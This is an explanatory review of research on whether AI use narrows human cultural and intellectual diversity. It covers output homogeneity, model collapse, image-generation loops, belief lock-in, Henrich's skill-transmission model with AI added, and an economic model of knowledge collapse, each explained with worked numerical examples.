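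This weakens the original result but doesn't eliminate it. In the original data, even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. Newer models also still often use the river, which appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

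Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and perhaps most people would choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people online to find out, but didn't use them because they suspected that an LLM had written most of them. In the writing-chain experiment, the AI stories were far less varied than the human ones, but the experiment used only one model. There is still no fair comparison of many people and many models on the same everyday requests.

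Users can get more variety from the same model by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the obvious answer, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

### When AI adds variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest contrary evidence. In the experiment, 844 people from 48 countries saw about six examples of creative uses for an everyday object, such as a tire or a shoe, and then suggested their own. In some groups all the examples came from earlier participants, and in others a few or many came from ChatGPT. Each new answer became an example for the next people in the same group, so the experiment could follow how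 ideas developed along a chain of 20 people.

Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas than groups that saw none, but not more creative ones. The effect on variety was modest, at 0.26 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means one group always comes out ahead. Without AI, ideas became more alike along the chain of participants because the same few examples influenced everyone. AI ideas seem to have interrupted this because they came from outside the group.

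That comparison favors AI more than most do, because the groups without AI were already converging and the experiment had no group of people who thought alone. Participants also saw AI ideas as they might online, but had to come up with their own answers instead of asking a chatbot to do the task. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that active use of AI may reduce variety while only seeing its ideas increases it. They expected passive exposure to be far more common, but about half of US adults now use chatbots, so active use matters a lot too.

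Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula that helps to explain how AI could push variety in either direction. If a share x of people use AI, the diversity of everything the population writes is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B.

Here H is the diversity of the texts people write alone, A is the diversity of the texts they write with AI, and B is the average difference between a text written alone and one written with AI. Together, these terms cover every possible pair of texts: two written alone, two written with AI, or one of each.

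Suppose that H is 0.5, A is 0.2 and B is 0.5. When half the population uses AI, diversity falls only to about 0.43. When everyone does, it falls to 0.2, so most of the loss comes late. Now suppose that B is 0.6, because AI-assisted texts are quite unlike human ones. Diversity rises slightly, to 0.52, when a quarter of the population uses AI, but still falls to 0.2 when everyone does. The first users of AI add variety whenever B is greater than H. A small study, or one done early in the spread of AI, could therefore find a gain that later turns into a loss.

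In their own experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to write very short stories and explain strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. People working alone blamed a passing cloud, aliens feeding on the stars, and an artist erasing an illusion. The explanations from the AI, a Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, repeatedly involved drifting sheets or waves of dark matter. Variety generally fell as more people used the AI. It fell most when they copied the AI's answer, and less when they edited an AI draft or had the AI finish their own. Using a mixture of models and working through ideas with the AI also preserved more variety.

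But people may not choose those options. Copying the AI's answer took the least effort and produced the answers raters liked best. Having the AI finish a human draft also improved quality, but saved almost no time.

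## What happens when AI models and people keep learning from each other?

AI models and people learn from each other in a loop. Developers train a model on text that people wrote. Other people read the model's output, copy some of it and pick up some of its habits. Developers then train the next model on a mixture of human text, AI text and text by people whom AI has influenced.

Suppose a chatbot leaves the soaking step out of a cassava recipe. A food blogger publishes the recipe, a reader cooks it and posts her own version, and the next chatbot is trained on both. The web now has two more recipes without the step, though no cook decided it was unnecessary.

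### How a rare variant disappears

Model collapse is the loss of quality and rare content when developers repeatedly train models on model output. It can happen even if each model matches its training data as closely as it can.

Suppose there are 100 cassava recipes, and two include a long soak. A model learns from them and writes 100 new recipes, each with a 2% chance of including the soak. Each later model learns only from the previous model's recipes. The number of recipes with the soak stays at two on average, but by chance it might go from two to three, then to one, then to zero. Once it reaches zero it can't recover, because later models have no recipes with the soak to learn from.

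The chance of losing the soak in the first round is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. For later rounds, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives the chance that a rare variant has disappeared as roughly e^(−cg), where c is the number of copies at the start and g falls from 1 in the first round to about 0.17 in the tenth.

| Recipes with the soak at the start, out of 100 | Chance that it has gone after 1 round | Chance that it has gone after 10 rounds |
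|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 2 | 13% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.6% | about 40% |
| 20 | almost zero | under 4% |

The number of copies matters more than their share. If 2,000 recipes out of 100,000 included the soak, it would almost certainly survive ten rounds. Very large datasets therefore protect anything that thousands of people have written down, but they do little to protect a recipe that two people from one village put online. Real models also tend to overproduce common answers, which speeds up the loss.

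### Does collapse happen if people keep the old data?

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text that the first model would have assigned high probability, but also strange text that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, the models got only slightly worse.

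Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't delete the old web every time they train a model. They trained series of small models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, later models got worse at predicting the original stories. When the new stories were added to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. The larger dataset didn't explain this, because models given just as much text, all of it from the previous model, still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping old data but not whether human data are special.

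Keeping old data stops a rare variant from vanishing, but the variant can still become much rarer. Suppose the 100 original cassava recipes stay online and ten models in turn each add 100 recipes without the soak. The share of recipes that include the soak falls from 2 in 100 to 2 in 1,100. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on photographs of faces and kept the old data. The generated faces still varied by gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

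*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% AI-generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who proved for a simple kind of model that errors stay below a fixed limit when data accumulate, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict. They think a catastrophic decline is unlikely but expect some rare content to be lost, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Two of them also worked on the 2024 reply, so their view isn't neutral. But it is useful to separate overall decline from the loss of rare content, because a chatbot could improve on every standard test while losing something like the village's recipe.

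### What filtering can and can't fix

Developers now put AI text into training data on purpose. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 fairly small models on different mixtures of web and AI text. With large datasets, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Models trained only on AI-written textbooks did notably worse in many subjects, and mixtures that included these textbooks showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. The study covered only one round of training on AI text, so it can't show the effects of repeated rounds.

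*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs, describes small models trained entirely on AI-written text. AI systems based the text on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, which kept it tied to human sources. With the same computing power, training on this text worked better than training on filtered web data. The models were competitive with others of similar size, but did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. When the developers asked a single large model for varied questions about the articles, the questions were too similar, so they used a program to choose each question's type, language and style at random. About 80% of the text was in English, and most of the rest was in a handful of European languages. The people who choose the source articles for such a model largely decide what it can pass on.

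Studies cited in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) found that filtered AI text was much better for training than unfiltered AI text, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies assume developers control the loop, know which model wrote a text, or have labels that show what is correct. Programs also can't check cultural works such as lullabies the way they can check sums.

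According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a perfect filter could keep repeated training stable, but a filter based on a narrow sample removes variety. For example, a filter trained on restaurant recipes might classify the long soak as an error.

### From 100 prompts to 12 motifs

AI systems can also lose variety without any new training. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected an image generator to a program that describes images. The generator made a picture from a prompt, the other program wrote a caption, and the caption became the next prompt, in a cycle that repeated without human intervention. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) compares this to a visual game of telephone.

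An image-generation experiment used 100 different prompts, but the final images fell into just 12 motifs, including Gothic cathedrals, landscapes and lighthouses, according to Bluewin's *Not creative at all*. The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal describes one run that began with a prompt about a prime minister trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal and ended with an image of an empty, expensively furnished room (Elgammal 2026, *‘Visual elevator music’*).

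Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that the images also converged when the experiment used other models, longer prompts or more randomness. In longer runs, the images settled after about 100 loops, though some suddenly switched to another generic motif hundreds of loops later. Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training data, because people tend to photograph the same kinds of things.

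Elgammal concludes that cultural stagnation is already happening, but the experiment can't show that because no people took part in the loop. People get bored with cathedrals, throw away dull pictures and bring in ideas from elsewhere. Some of the loss also comes from switching between pictures and words, and Elgammal acknowledges that a person's caption would leave out most of a picture too. The experiment is better evidence about unattended systems, such as a website that generates and captions its own illustrations without an editor.

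Stories can become more diverse when people and AI models both contribute. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, networks of AI agents and mixed networks as they produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only stories were the most diverse at first but became less so. The mixed networks started lower, gained the most and ended up the most diverse. But in the writing chains that Li and colleagues studied, all-human stories were the most varied.

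### The lock-in hypothesis

Lock-in means that present beliefs or values become so entrenched that they no longer change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could happen because chatbots learn beliefs from people and repeat them back with more authority.

In their formal model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many hours cassava needs to soak. Everyone gets a new, imprecise measurement each round. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. People don't talk to each other, and they treat the AI as an independent source even though it has learned from them. Someone who believes the answer is 20 hours may therefore hear "20 hours" from the AI and count her own opinion twice.

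Each round trip between the AI and the people multiplies this borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence grows only by a fixed amount each round. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the factor is 0.99, so slightly more trust would cause lock-in.

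Having hundreds of millions of users may not make this condition easy for a chatbot to meet, because λ₁ may shrink as the number of users grows. If the AI averages its users' opinions instead of counting each one as separate evidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and abilities that AI systems develop without human data could counteract lock-in. Their model describes how lock-in could happen, but they don't estimate either weight for a real chatbot, so it can't be used to judge how close lock-in is.

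They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small GPT model played people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as a failure for not retiring. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions started out divided and converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and nobody received any new evidence. Real people might be harder to persuade, or might stop consulting the authority.

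### Did new GPT versions make users' ideas less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that people had with GPT models through a free website over one year. They extracted millions of concepts from the messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted a collection of messages as diverse if its concepts were far apart on the tree. Their main measure covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

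On that measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three version changes with available data. For one of the three, the result was weak or reversed on several other measures. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

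A new version of a model could reduce diversity without any feedback loop. For example, it might refuse more questions about religion or give answers that lead to a narrower set of follow-up questions. Users would react to these changes even if the model had learned nothing from its users. People may also paste AI text into their messages, which would make the messages more alike without changing anyone's beliefs.

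Qiu and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. They removed messages that followed a template, and their analysis of active users compared people with themselves. They argue that most outside influences change gradually and so wouldn't change the trend on the day of an update. A sudden news event still could, and because two of the three versions have the same date in their names, a single event may have affected both. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments. A good experiment would give some users a model trained on recent conversations and others a model that is the same except that it was trained without them. If the loop is responsible, only the first group's ideas should narrow.

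### One AI or many?

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Culture* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2024) tested whether separate AI systems for different countries would preserve more cultural diversity than a shared one. It used agent-based simulations, in which simulated people and AI systems influence each other's beliefs according to set rules. Less globalized AI helped preserve diversity in the short run but risked eliminating it in the long run. One possible reason is that a national AI makes each country more uniform, which leaves fewer local alternatives if a belief from elsewhere starts to spread. The risk was greater when people and AI systems were less grounded in each other's beliefs. This seems to conflict with the lock-in model, in which learning from each other causes the problem. Both results depend on the rules the researchers chose, so neither is a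 forecast.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) describes an experiment in which having several models gave more lasting benefits. Hodel and West divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models, then retrained the models for ten rounds on their pooled output. The single model did best at first, but four models did best over the ten rounds as a whole, and the advantage of having more models grew with time.

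But Hodel and West measured how well their models predicted Wikipedia text, while Hendriks and colleagues measured the variety of beliefs in a simulated population. Hodel and West's models also began with different training data, whereas commercial chatbots learn from much of the same web, so adding another such chatbot might help much less.

### Which links have researchers measured?

Researchers have good evidence that AI text reaches training data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages contain it. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran an AI-text detector on two large public training datasets that developers had already filtered for quality. The estimated share of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply, so the filters miss some of it. But leading AI companies don't publish their training data,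 and the experiments on repeated training used small models, so serious damage to the largest models is still an assumption.

There is much better evidence that people learn words from models than that they learn beliefs from them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that words favored by ChatGPT became more common in 360,000 academic talks and in podcasts. It also cites an estimate that authors used LLMs on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. WildChat offers only indirect evidence about beliefs, and none of these studies follows a belief from people to a model, then to other people, and then to a later model.

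The word "delve" comes closest to a complete loop between models and people. The same review links the overuse of such words to the training stage in which models learn from people's ratings, and podcast speakers then picked up "delve". Both models and speakers later used the word less, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should have made them use it more.

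## Would human culture stop accumulating improvements?

A culture can become more uniform and still improve, as medicine did when doctors in many countries adopted the same treatments. Uniformity matters more if new improvements depend on people doing things differently. In the best-known model of that process, which assumes that AI never discovers anything itself, heavy reliance on AI slows improvement but stops it only under fairly specific conditions.

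### How a skill improves when most learners fall short

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) set out to explain how a skill can improve over generations even though most people end up worse at it than the person they learned from.

Suppose 1,000 apprentice weavers all copy the best weaver of the previous generation. Most do worse than she did because they miss or misremember details. A few do better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation copies the best of these few, so one rare success becomes everyone's starting point and the failures do no lasting harm.

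In the model, α is how far the most common result falls below the level of the weaver the learners copied, and β is how widely the results spread. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The tail puts the average 0.577β above the most common result, so the average learner falls short of the weaver by α − 0.577β.

In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N learners can expect to beat the most common result by β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common result is itself α below the old best. The new best therefore differs from the old best by

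−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Mean skill changes by the same amount each generation, because the average stays a fixed distance below the best.

If α is 7 and β is 1, the best of 1,000 weavers beats the most common result by 7.48, and skill rises by 0.48 per generation. The best of 400 beats it by only 6.57, so skill falls by 0.43. Skill holds steady with e^(α/β − 0.577) weavers, or about 616. A wider spread speeds up progress even though it produces more bad cloth, because nobody copies the bad cloth.

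### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Fish bones also disappear from the record, though Henrich notes that one archaeologist suggested the bones came from seals' stomachs.

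Isolated Tasmanians could learn only from each other, and Henrich estimates that about 800 to 1,000 people were learning any given skill. When fewer people learn, a hard skill can be lost while an easier one keeps improving. In Henrich's model, where a higher α means a skill is harder to learn, a group of 400 weavers gets worse at a technique with an α of 7 but still improves by 1.57 per generation at one with an α of 5. His explanation assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

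Henrich doubts that the Tasmanians had so few tools because they didn't need more. He points out that people in Tierra del Fuego, which has a similar but harsher climate, had nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they stayed in contact with the mainland.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmanian history. They argue that archaeologists have firm evidence of only one lost type of artifact, bone points, which a person could make by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they stopped making these, Tasmanians wove baskets and passed on songs, dances and creation stories that were probably harder to learn. Vaesen and colleagues also consider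 the Tasmanians' boats seaworthy, while Henrich considers them crude.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and rarely all copy one expert. If people learned only from their parents, population size wouldn't matter. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that a little learning from experts is enough. If people copy the best performer a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p, which slows gains and losses but doesn't change which one occurs. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, mostly say they learned from their parents, but young men also learn to hunt from great elephant hunters.

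Laboratory experiments mostly support the model. When participants tied knots, solved jigsaw puzzles or built virtual totem poles, larger groups usually developed better techniques. In one experiment, groups saw how to make a simple tool and a better but more complex one. Small groups were more likely to lose the complex one for good.

The evidence from real societies is weaker. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only two supported population size. Henrich and colleagues respond that several of the negative studies used much the same data, and that the studies counted everyone in a local population when the relevant number is how many people learn from each other. According to a review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, more than two-thirds of tests don't support the population-size hypothesis. Among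 hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. But in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, although Collard is one of the model's critics.

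Most of this dispute is about N, the number of learners. AI doesn't reduce the number of people, so its effect on α and β matters more here.

### Adding AI to the model

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to people who learn and work with AI. The paper distinguishes complement use, in which AI helps with work that people still do themselves, from substitute use, in which AI does most of it. A weaver is a complement user if she asks a chatbot for ideas and then designs her own pattern, and a substitute user if she takes a pattern that AI designed, changes a color or two, and weaves it.

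Both kinds of use reduce α, because AI helps the typical person get closer to the expert. Both also reduce β, because AI makes people's work more alike. In the main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitute use cuts both by 50%.

The table applies these cuts to the 1,000 weavers. The figures only illustrate the formula and aren't results from either paper.

| | α | β | Average learner compared with the weaver they copied | Change in mean skill per generation | Weavers needed to avoid decline |
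|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 1 | −6.42 | +0.48 | 616 |
| Complement use | 5.6 | 0.95 | −5.05 | +1.51 | 204 |
| Substitute use | 3.5 | 0.5 | −3.21 | +0.24 | 616 |

Complement use triples the rate of improvement because it brings the typical weaver much closer to the expert while preserving nearly all of the spread. Substitute use halves both parts of the formula, so it halves the growth.

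With only 400 weavers, skill falls by 0.43 per generation without AI, and substitute use roughly halves that loss, to 0.22. Having AI do most of the work could therefore prolong a dying craft, though complement use would turn the loss into a gain of 0.64.

In this example, substitute use cuts β by 50%, which nearly stops improvement. A 53% cut would reduce growth to about zero, and a 60% cut would make skill decline by 0.51 per generation. Nobody has measured these cuts accurately enough to tell such cases apart.

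Zhong and colleagues' own simulations use a skill that is much easier to copy, with an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. The population with substitute users did better at first, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations. The delay probably occurs because each simulation starts with only 10% of people using AI, and the others keep supplying variation until they switch. If everyone used AI from the start, the formula would put complement users ahead by the second generation. A generation here is one round of learning, which Henrich says could be as short as a season, so 18 generations needn't take centuries.

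For this easier skill, complement use has almost no benefit. The formula gives growth of 2.76 per generation, compared with 2.74 without AI and 1.37 with substitute use. In general, AI use slows improvement if

(percentage cut in β) ÷ (percentage cut in α) > α ÷ [β(0.577 + ln N)].

The right-hand side is 0.94 for the weavers and 0.27 for the easier skill. AI can therefore narrow the spread more without slowing progress when a skill is hard to copy, because its help is worth more. The right-hand side shrinks as N grows, since a larger population benefits more from its spread. Zhong and colleagues' formula therefore implies that larger populations can tolerate less loss of variation, although they write the opposite.

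### Why people would choose the slower path

In a mixed population, everybody copies the same best weaver. The average substitute user ends up 3.2 below her, the average complement user 5.1 and the average non-user 6.4. Each person sees an advantage in substitute use, even though everyone's descendants would do better if nobody chose it.

In Zhong and colleagues' model, each person compares scores with someone chosen at random and is more likely to copy how that person uses AI if that person's score is higher. Even a lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of being copied. Substitute use eventually spread to the whole population, and changing the learning parameters affected only how quickly this happened.

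This result follows almost directly from the assumptions that substitute use raises the typical score most and that people care only about that score. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) relaxes the second assumption by adding a crowding penalty for work that resembles everyone else's. If a thousand nearly identical cloths are hard to sell, substitute use could stop spreading before everyone adopts it.

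How people choose whom to copy also matters. Zhong and colleagues' learners copy the best performer's skill but a random person's use of AI. Suppose half of the 1,000 weavers are complement users and half are substitute users. The best complement user is expected to beat the old expert by 0.85, while the best substitute user is expected to fall short by 0.10. The new best weaver will therefore usually be a complement user, and complement use could spread if apprentices copied her use of AI along with her weaving. To do that, they would need to know how she uses AI, which they can't learn from the finished cloth.

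### Can separate groups protect complement use?

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues propose group selection, in which groups with better habits do better in the long run and other groups copy them. Biologists and anthropologists use the same idea to explain how altruism can spread even though it puts the individual at a disadvantage.

To test it, they divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One started without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned skills from the best performer in their own group, but they could copy the way someone in another group used AI. When 85% of this copying stayed within groups, complement use eventually spread to all three. The boundaries kept substitute use out of the complement group long enough for that group's greater variation to produce better skills. Without groups, substitute use took over. Using ten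 groups gave a similar result to using three.

Even the latest version of the paper is inconsistent about how strong the boundaries must be. In the main example, complement use prevails when 85% of copying stays within groups, but in a wider set of simulations it prevails only above about 90%. The example and the simulations also assume different effects of AI, and neither uses the 20% and 5% cuts from the earlier comparison. It is safest to conclude that the boundaries must be strong, without specifying a threshold.

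The winning strategy may also be worse than using no AI. In the main three-group example, both kinds of AI use cut α by 20%, while complement use cuts β by 40% and substitute use cuts it by 50%. If α and β are otherwise the same as in the earlier simulations, the formula gives growth of 2.19 per generation without AI, 1.12 with complement use and 0.80 with substitute use. Group selection would then preserve complement use over substitute use, even though complement use also cuts growth by about half.

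Strong boundaries also leave each group with fewer learners, which is the problem Henrich saw in Tasmania. If 1,000 weavers split into three groups that learn only from their own members, each group has about 333 learners. Without AI, growth of 0.48 then becomes a decline of 0.61. Complement users would still improve, but by 0.47 instead of 1.51.

Separate groups can make up for some of this when they meet. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models groups that develop different inventions and then combine them when people migrate. Henrich's formula can't represent such combinations, because it puts all skill on one scale from worse to better. If one group invented a new loom and another a new dye, neither would simply be ahead. Groups that mostly keep to themselves but sometimes trade ideas might therefore do better than one large population or several isolated ones.

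### How realistic are the numbers?

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. But researchers have measured α and β for at least one real skill. Bell (2015), in *Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, studied women in Tonga who were learning a new weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the women's skill levels did follow a Gumbel distribution, and the estimates implied that Tongans could lose the technique if the teachers weren't skilled enough. They had already lost it once, after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. A similar study could have some learners use AI and others work without it, then compare the two groups' typical results and spread.

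Existing studies show that people who use AI write more similar texts, but they don't measure β, the spread in how good the results are. A thousand weavers could make similar patterns with very different skill. Variety in content and variety in quality are probably related, since someone who tries something unusual is more likely to fail badly or succeed brilliantly, but nobody has shown how closely.

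The model also assumes that AI narrows the spread of results at both ends. If AI mainly helped weak weavers and the best did not change, results would become more similar but progress would not slow, because the next generation copies only the best. Progress slows when AI makes top performers more conventional or discourages potential top performers from experimenting.

The model also simplifies by holding α and β constant. With α fixed, a skill that improves now will improve forever. Real skills tend to get harder to learn as they advance, so α should rise until growth stops. For 1,000 weavers with a β of 1, growth stops when α reaches 7.48. In this version of the model, substitute use delays improvements by making progress half as fast, but it leaves the ceiling unchanged because it cuts α and β by the same proportion. Complement use raises the ceiling to 8.89, which allows improvements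 that people would never otherwise have made.

Learners who are losing a skill can also respond by practicing more, which would lower α, according to Vaesen and colleagues. AI use could have the opposite effect. Zhong and colleagues give a substitute user credit for whatever she produces with AI, even if she couldn't produce it alone. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, by contrast, each person's own skill falls toward a minimum while they rely on AI and recovers when they work without it. A society could then score well on what it produces with AI, for as long as the AI systems were available, but have few people left who could teach the craft.

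### When AI makes discoveries itself

In Zhong and colleagues' model, AI helps people copy the best human but never gives them anything better to copy. This assumption was false for Go by 2016, when AlphaGo found moves that professional players later adopted.

Suppose AI improves on the best weaver's technique by an amount d each generation, and people copy the improved version. The growth rate rises by d for everyone. People who use AI as a substitute would need a d of only about 0.24 to match the progress of a society without AI. But people who use AI as a complement could copy the same discoveries, so they would still improve by 1.27 more per generation than those who use it as a substitute.

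That lead lasts only while the best people can still beat the AI. Once no learner can surpass the AI, everyone copies it, and human skill rises exactly as fast as the AI improves. Human variation no longer affects the rate of progress, and substitute users have the advantage of staying closest to the AI. People's results would keep getting better, perhaps faster than ever, but human culture would no longer persist in the sense of *improvement*, because machines would produce all the new and better variants.

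Zhong and colleagues suggest two other ways AI could offset the loss of variation. First, it might speed up each round of learning. If substitute use halved the gain per round but also halved the time a round took, progress per year would stay the same. Second, culture might advance a long way before it stalled, and by then new AI systems could supply the missing variation.

They expect AI to help most where the goal is clear, as in Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, and to pose more risk where the goal is to find new things worth doing. Many fields involve both. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so AI can search for proofs without a person judging each attempt, but mathematicians also decide which questions are interesting. In weaving, a program could test millions of designs to find the strongest cloth, but it could learn which cloth is most beautiful only from people whose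 taste it may already have influenced.

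## What happens to shared knowledge when people rely on AI advice?

When people work out an answer for themselves, others often learn something from it. AI advice can make that work unnecessary, so people's decisions may improve while their society's shared knowledge shrinks. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off. In the model's worst case, which the paper calls knowledge collapse, people stop learning and shared general knowledge falls to zero as a result.

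### Learning that also helps other people

The model separates general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of one's own case. A cook preparing cassava needs to know how soaking removes cyanide and how bitter today's roots are. If she tries several soaking times, she learns about both and gets a safe dinner. Her neighbors also benefit from what she learns about soaking, but nobody pays her for that, so even without AI, people learn less than would be best for the group.

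Now suppose an AI system looks at a photo of her roots and tells her to soak them for 30 hours. She has less reason to experiment, and her neighbors learn nothing. General knowledge gives her more reason to experiment, because the better she understands soaking, the more she can do with what she learns about her own roots. A chatbot that explained the chemistry might therefore lead her to learn more.

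### How the stock of knowledge changes

Acemoglu and colleagues describe the stock of general knowledge with the formula

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE) + Σ².

X(t) is the stock of general knowledge in period t, measured as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance (the average squared error) of people's best estimate. E is the total effort people put into learning, λ is the amount of general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is the uncertainty that changes in the world add each period. New diseases appear, software gets updated, and farmers plant new varieties of cassava, so old knowledge goes out of date unless people keep learning.

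Suppose changes in the world add 0.5 to the variance each period (Σ² = 0.5) and learning adds 0.5 to the stock of knowledge (λE = 0.5). The stock is the inverse of the variance, and it settles at about 0.78. Each period, learning raises the stock to 1.28, which lowers the variance to 0.78. Changes in the world then raise the variance to 1.28, which returns the stock to 0.78. If AI advice halves λE to 0.25, the stock settles at about 0.59. In the model, people are right about the general question if their estimate is within one unit of the truth, so their chance of being right falls from 62% to 56%.

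That loss is fairly mild, given that effort fell by half. When the stock is small, it varies roughly with the square root of effort, so cutting effort to a quarter only halves the stock.

But the drop from 62% to 56% would reduce the reward for learning about one's own case by about 10%, because that reward depends partly on general knowledge. People would then learn even less, which would lower the stock of general knowledge again.

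### When the decline ends in collapse

Whether this spiral stops depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward falls. In the model, exerting effort e lowers a person's utility by eᶜ/c. (The paper calls the exponent α, which is unrelated to the α in Henrich's model of skill.) If c is 2, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 10%. If c is 1.25, the same cut reduces effort by about a third.

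Collapse becomes a stable outcome when c is below 1.25. Suppose people are doing just enough to maintain a very small stock of knowledge, and the stock then halves. Maintaining the smaller stock takes a quarter of the effort. If c is 2, people put in 71% of their earlier effort, so the stock recovers. If c is 1.2, they put in 18%, and the stock keeps shrinking toward zero.

When c is below 1.25, the outcome also depends on how much general knowledge a society starts with. A society with plenty can keep it, but one that drops below a critical level eventually loses it all. More accurate AI advice raises that critical level, and past a certain accuracy every society eventually loses all its general knowledge. When c is above 1.25, there is no critical level, but general knowledge still declines as advice improves and approaches zero if the advice becomes accurate enough.

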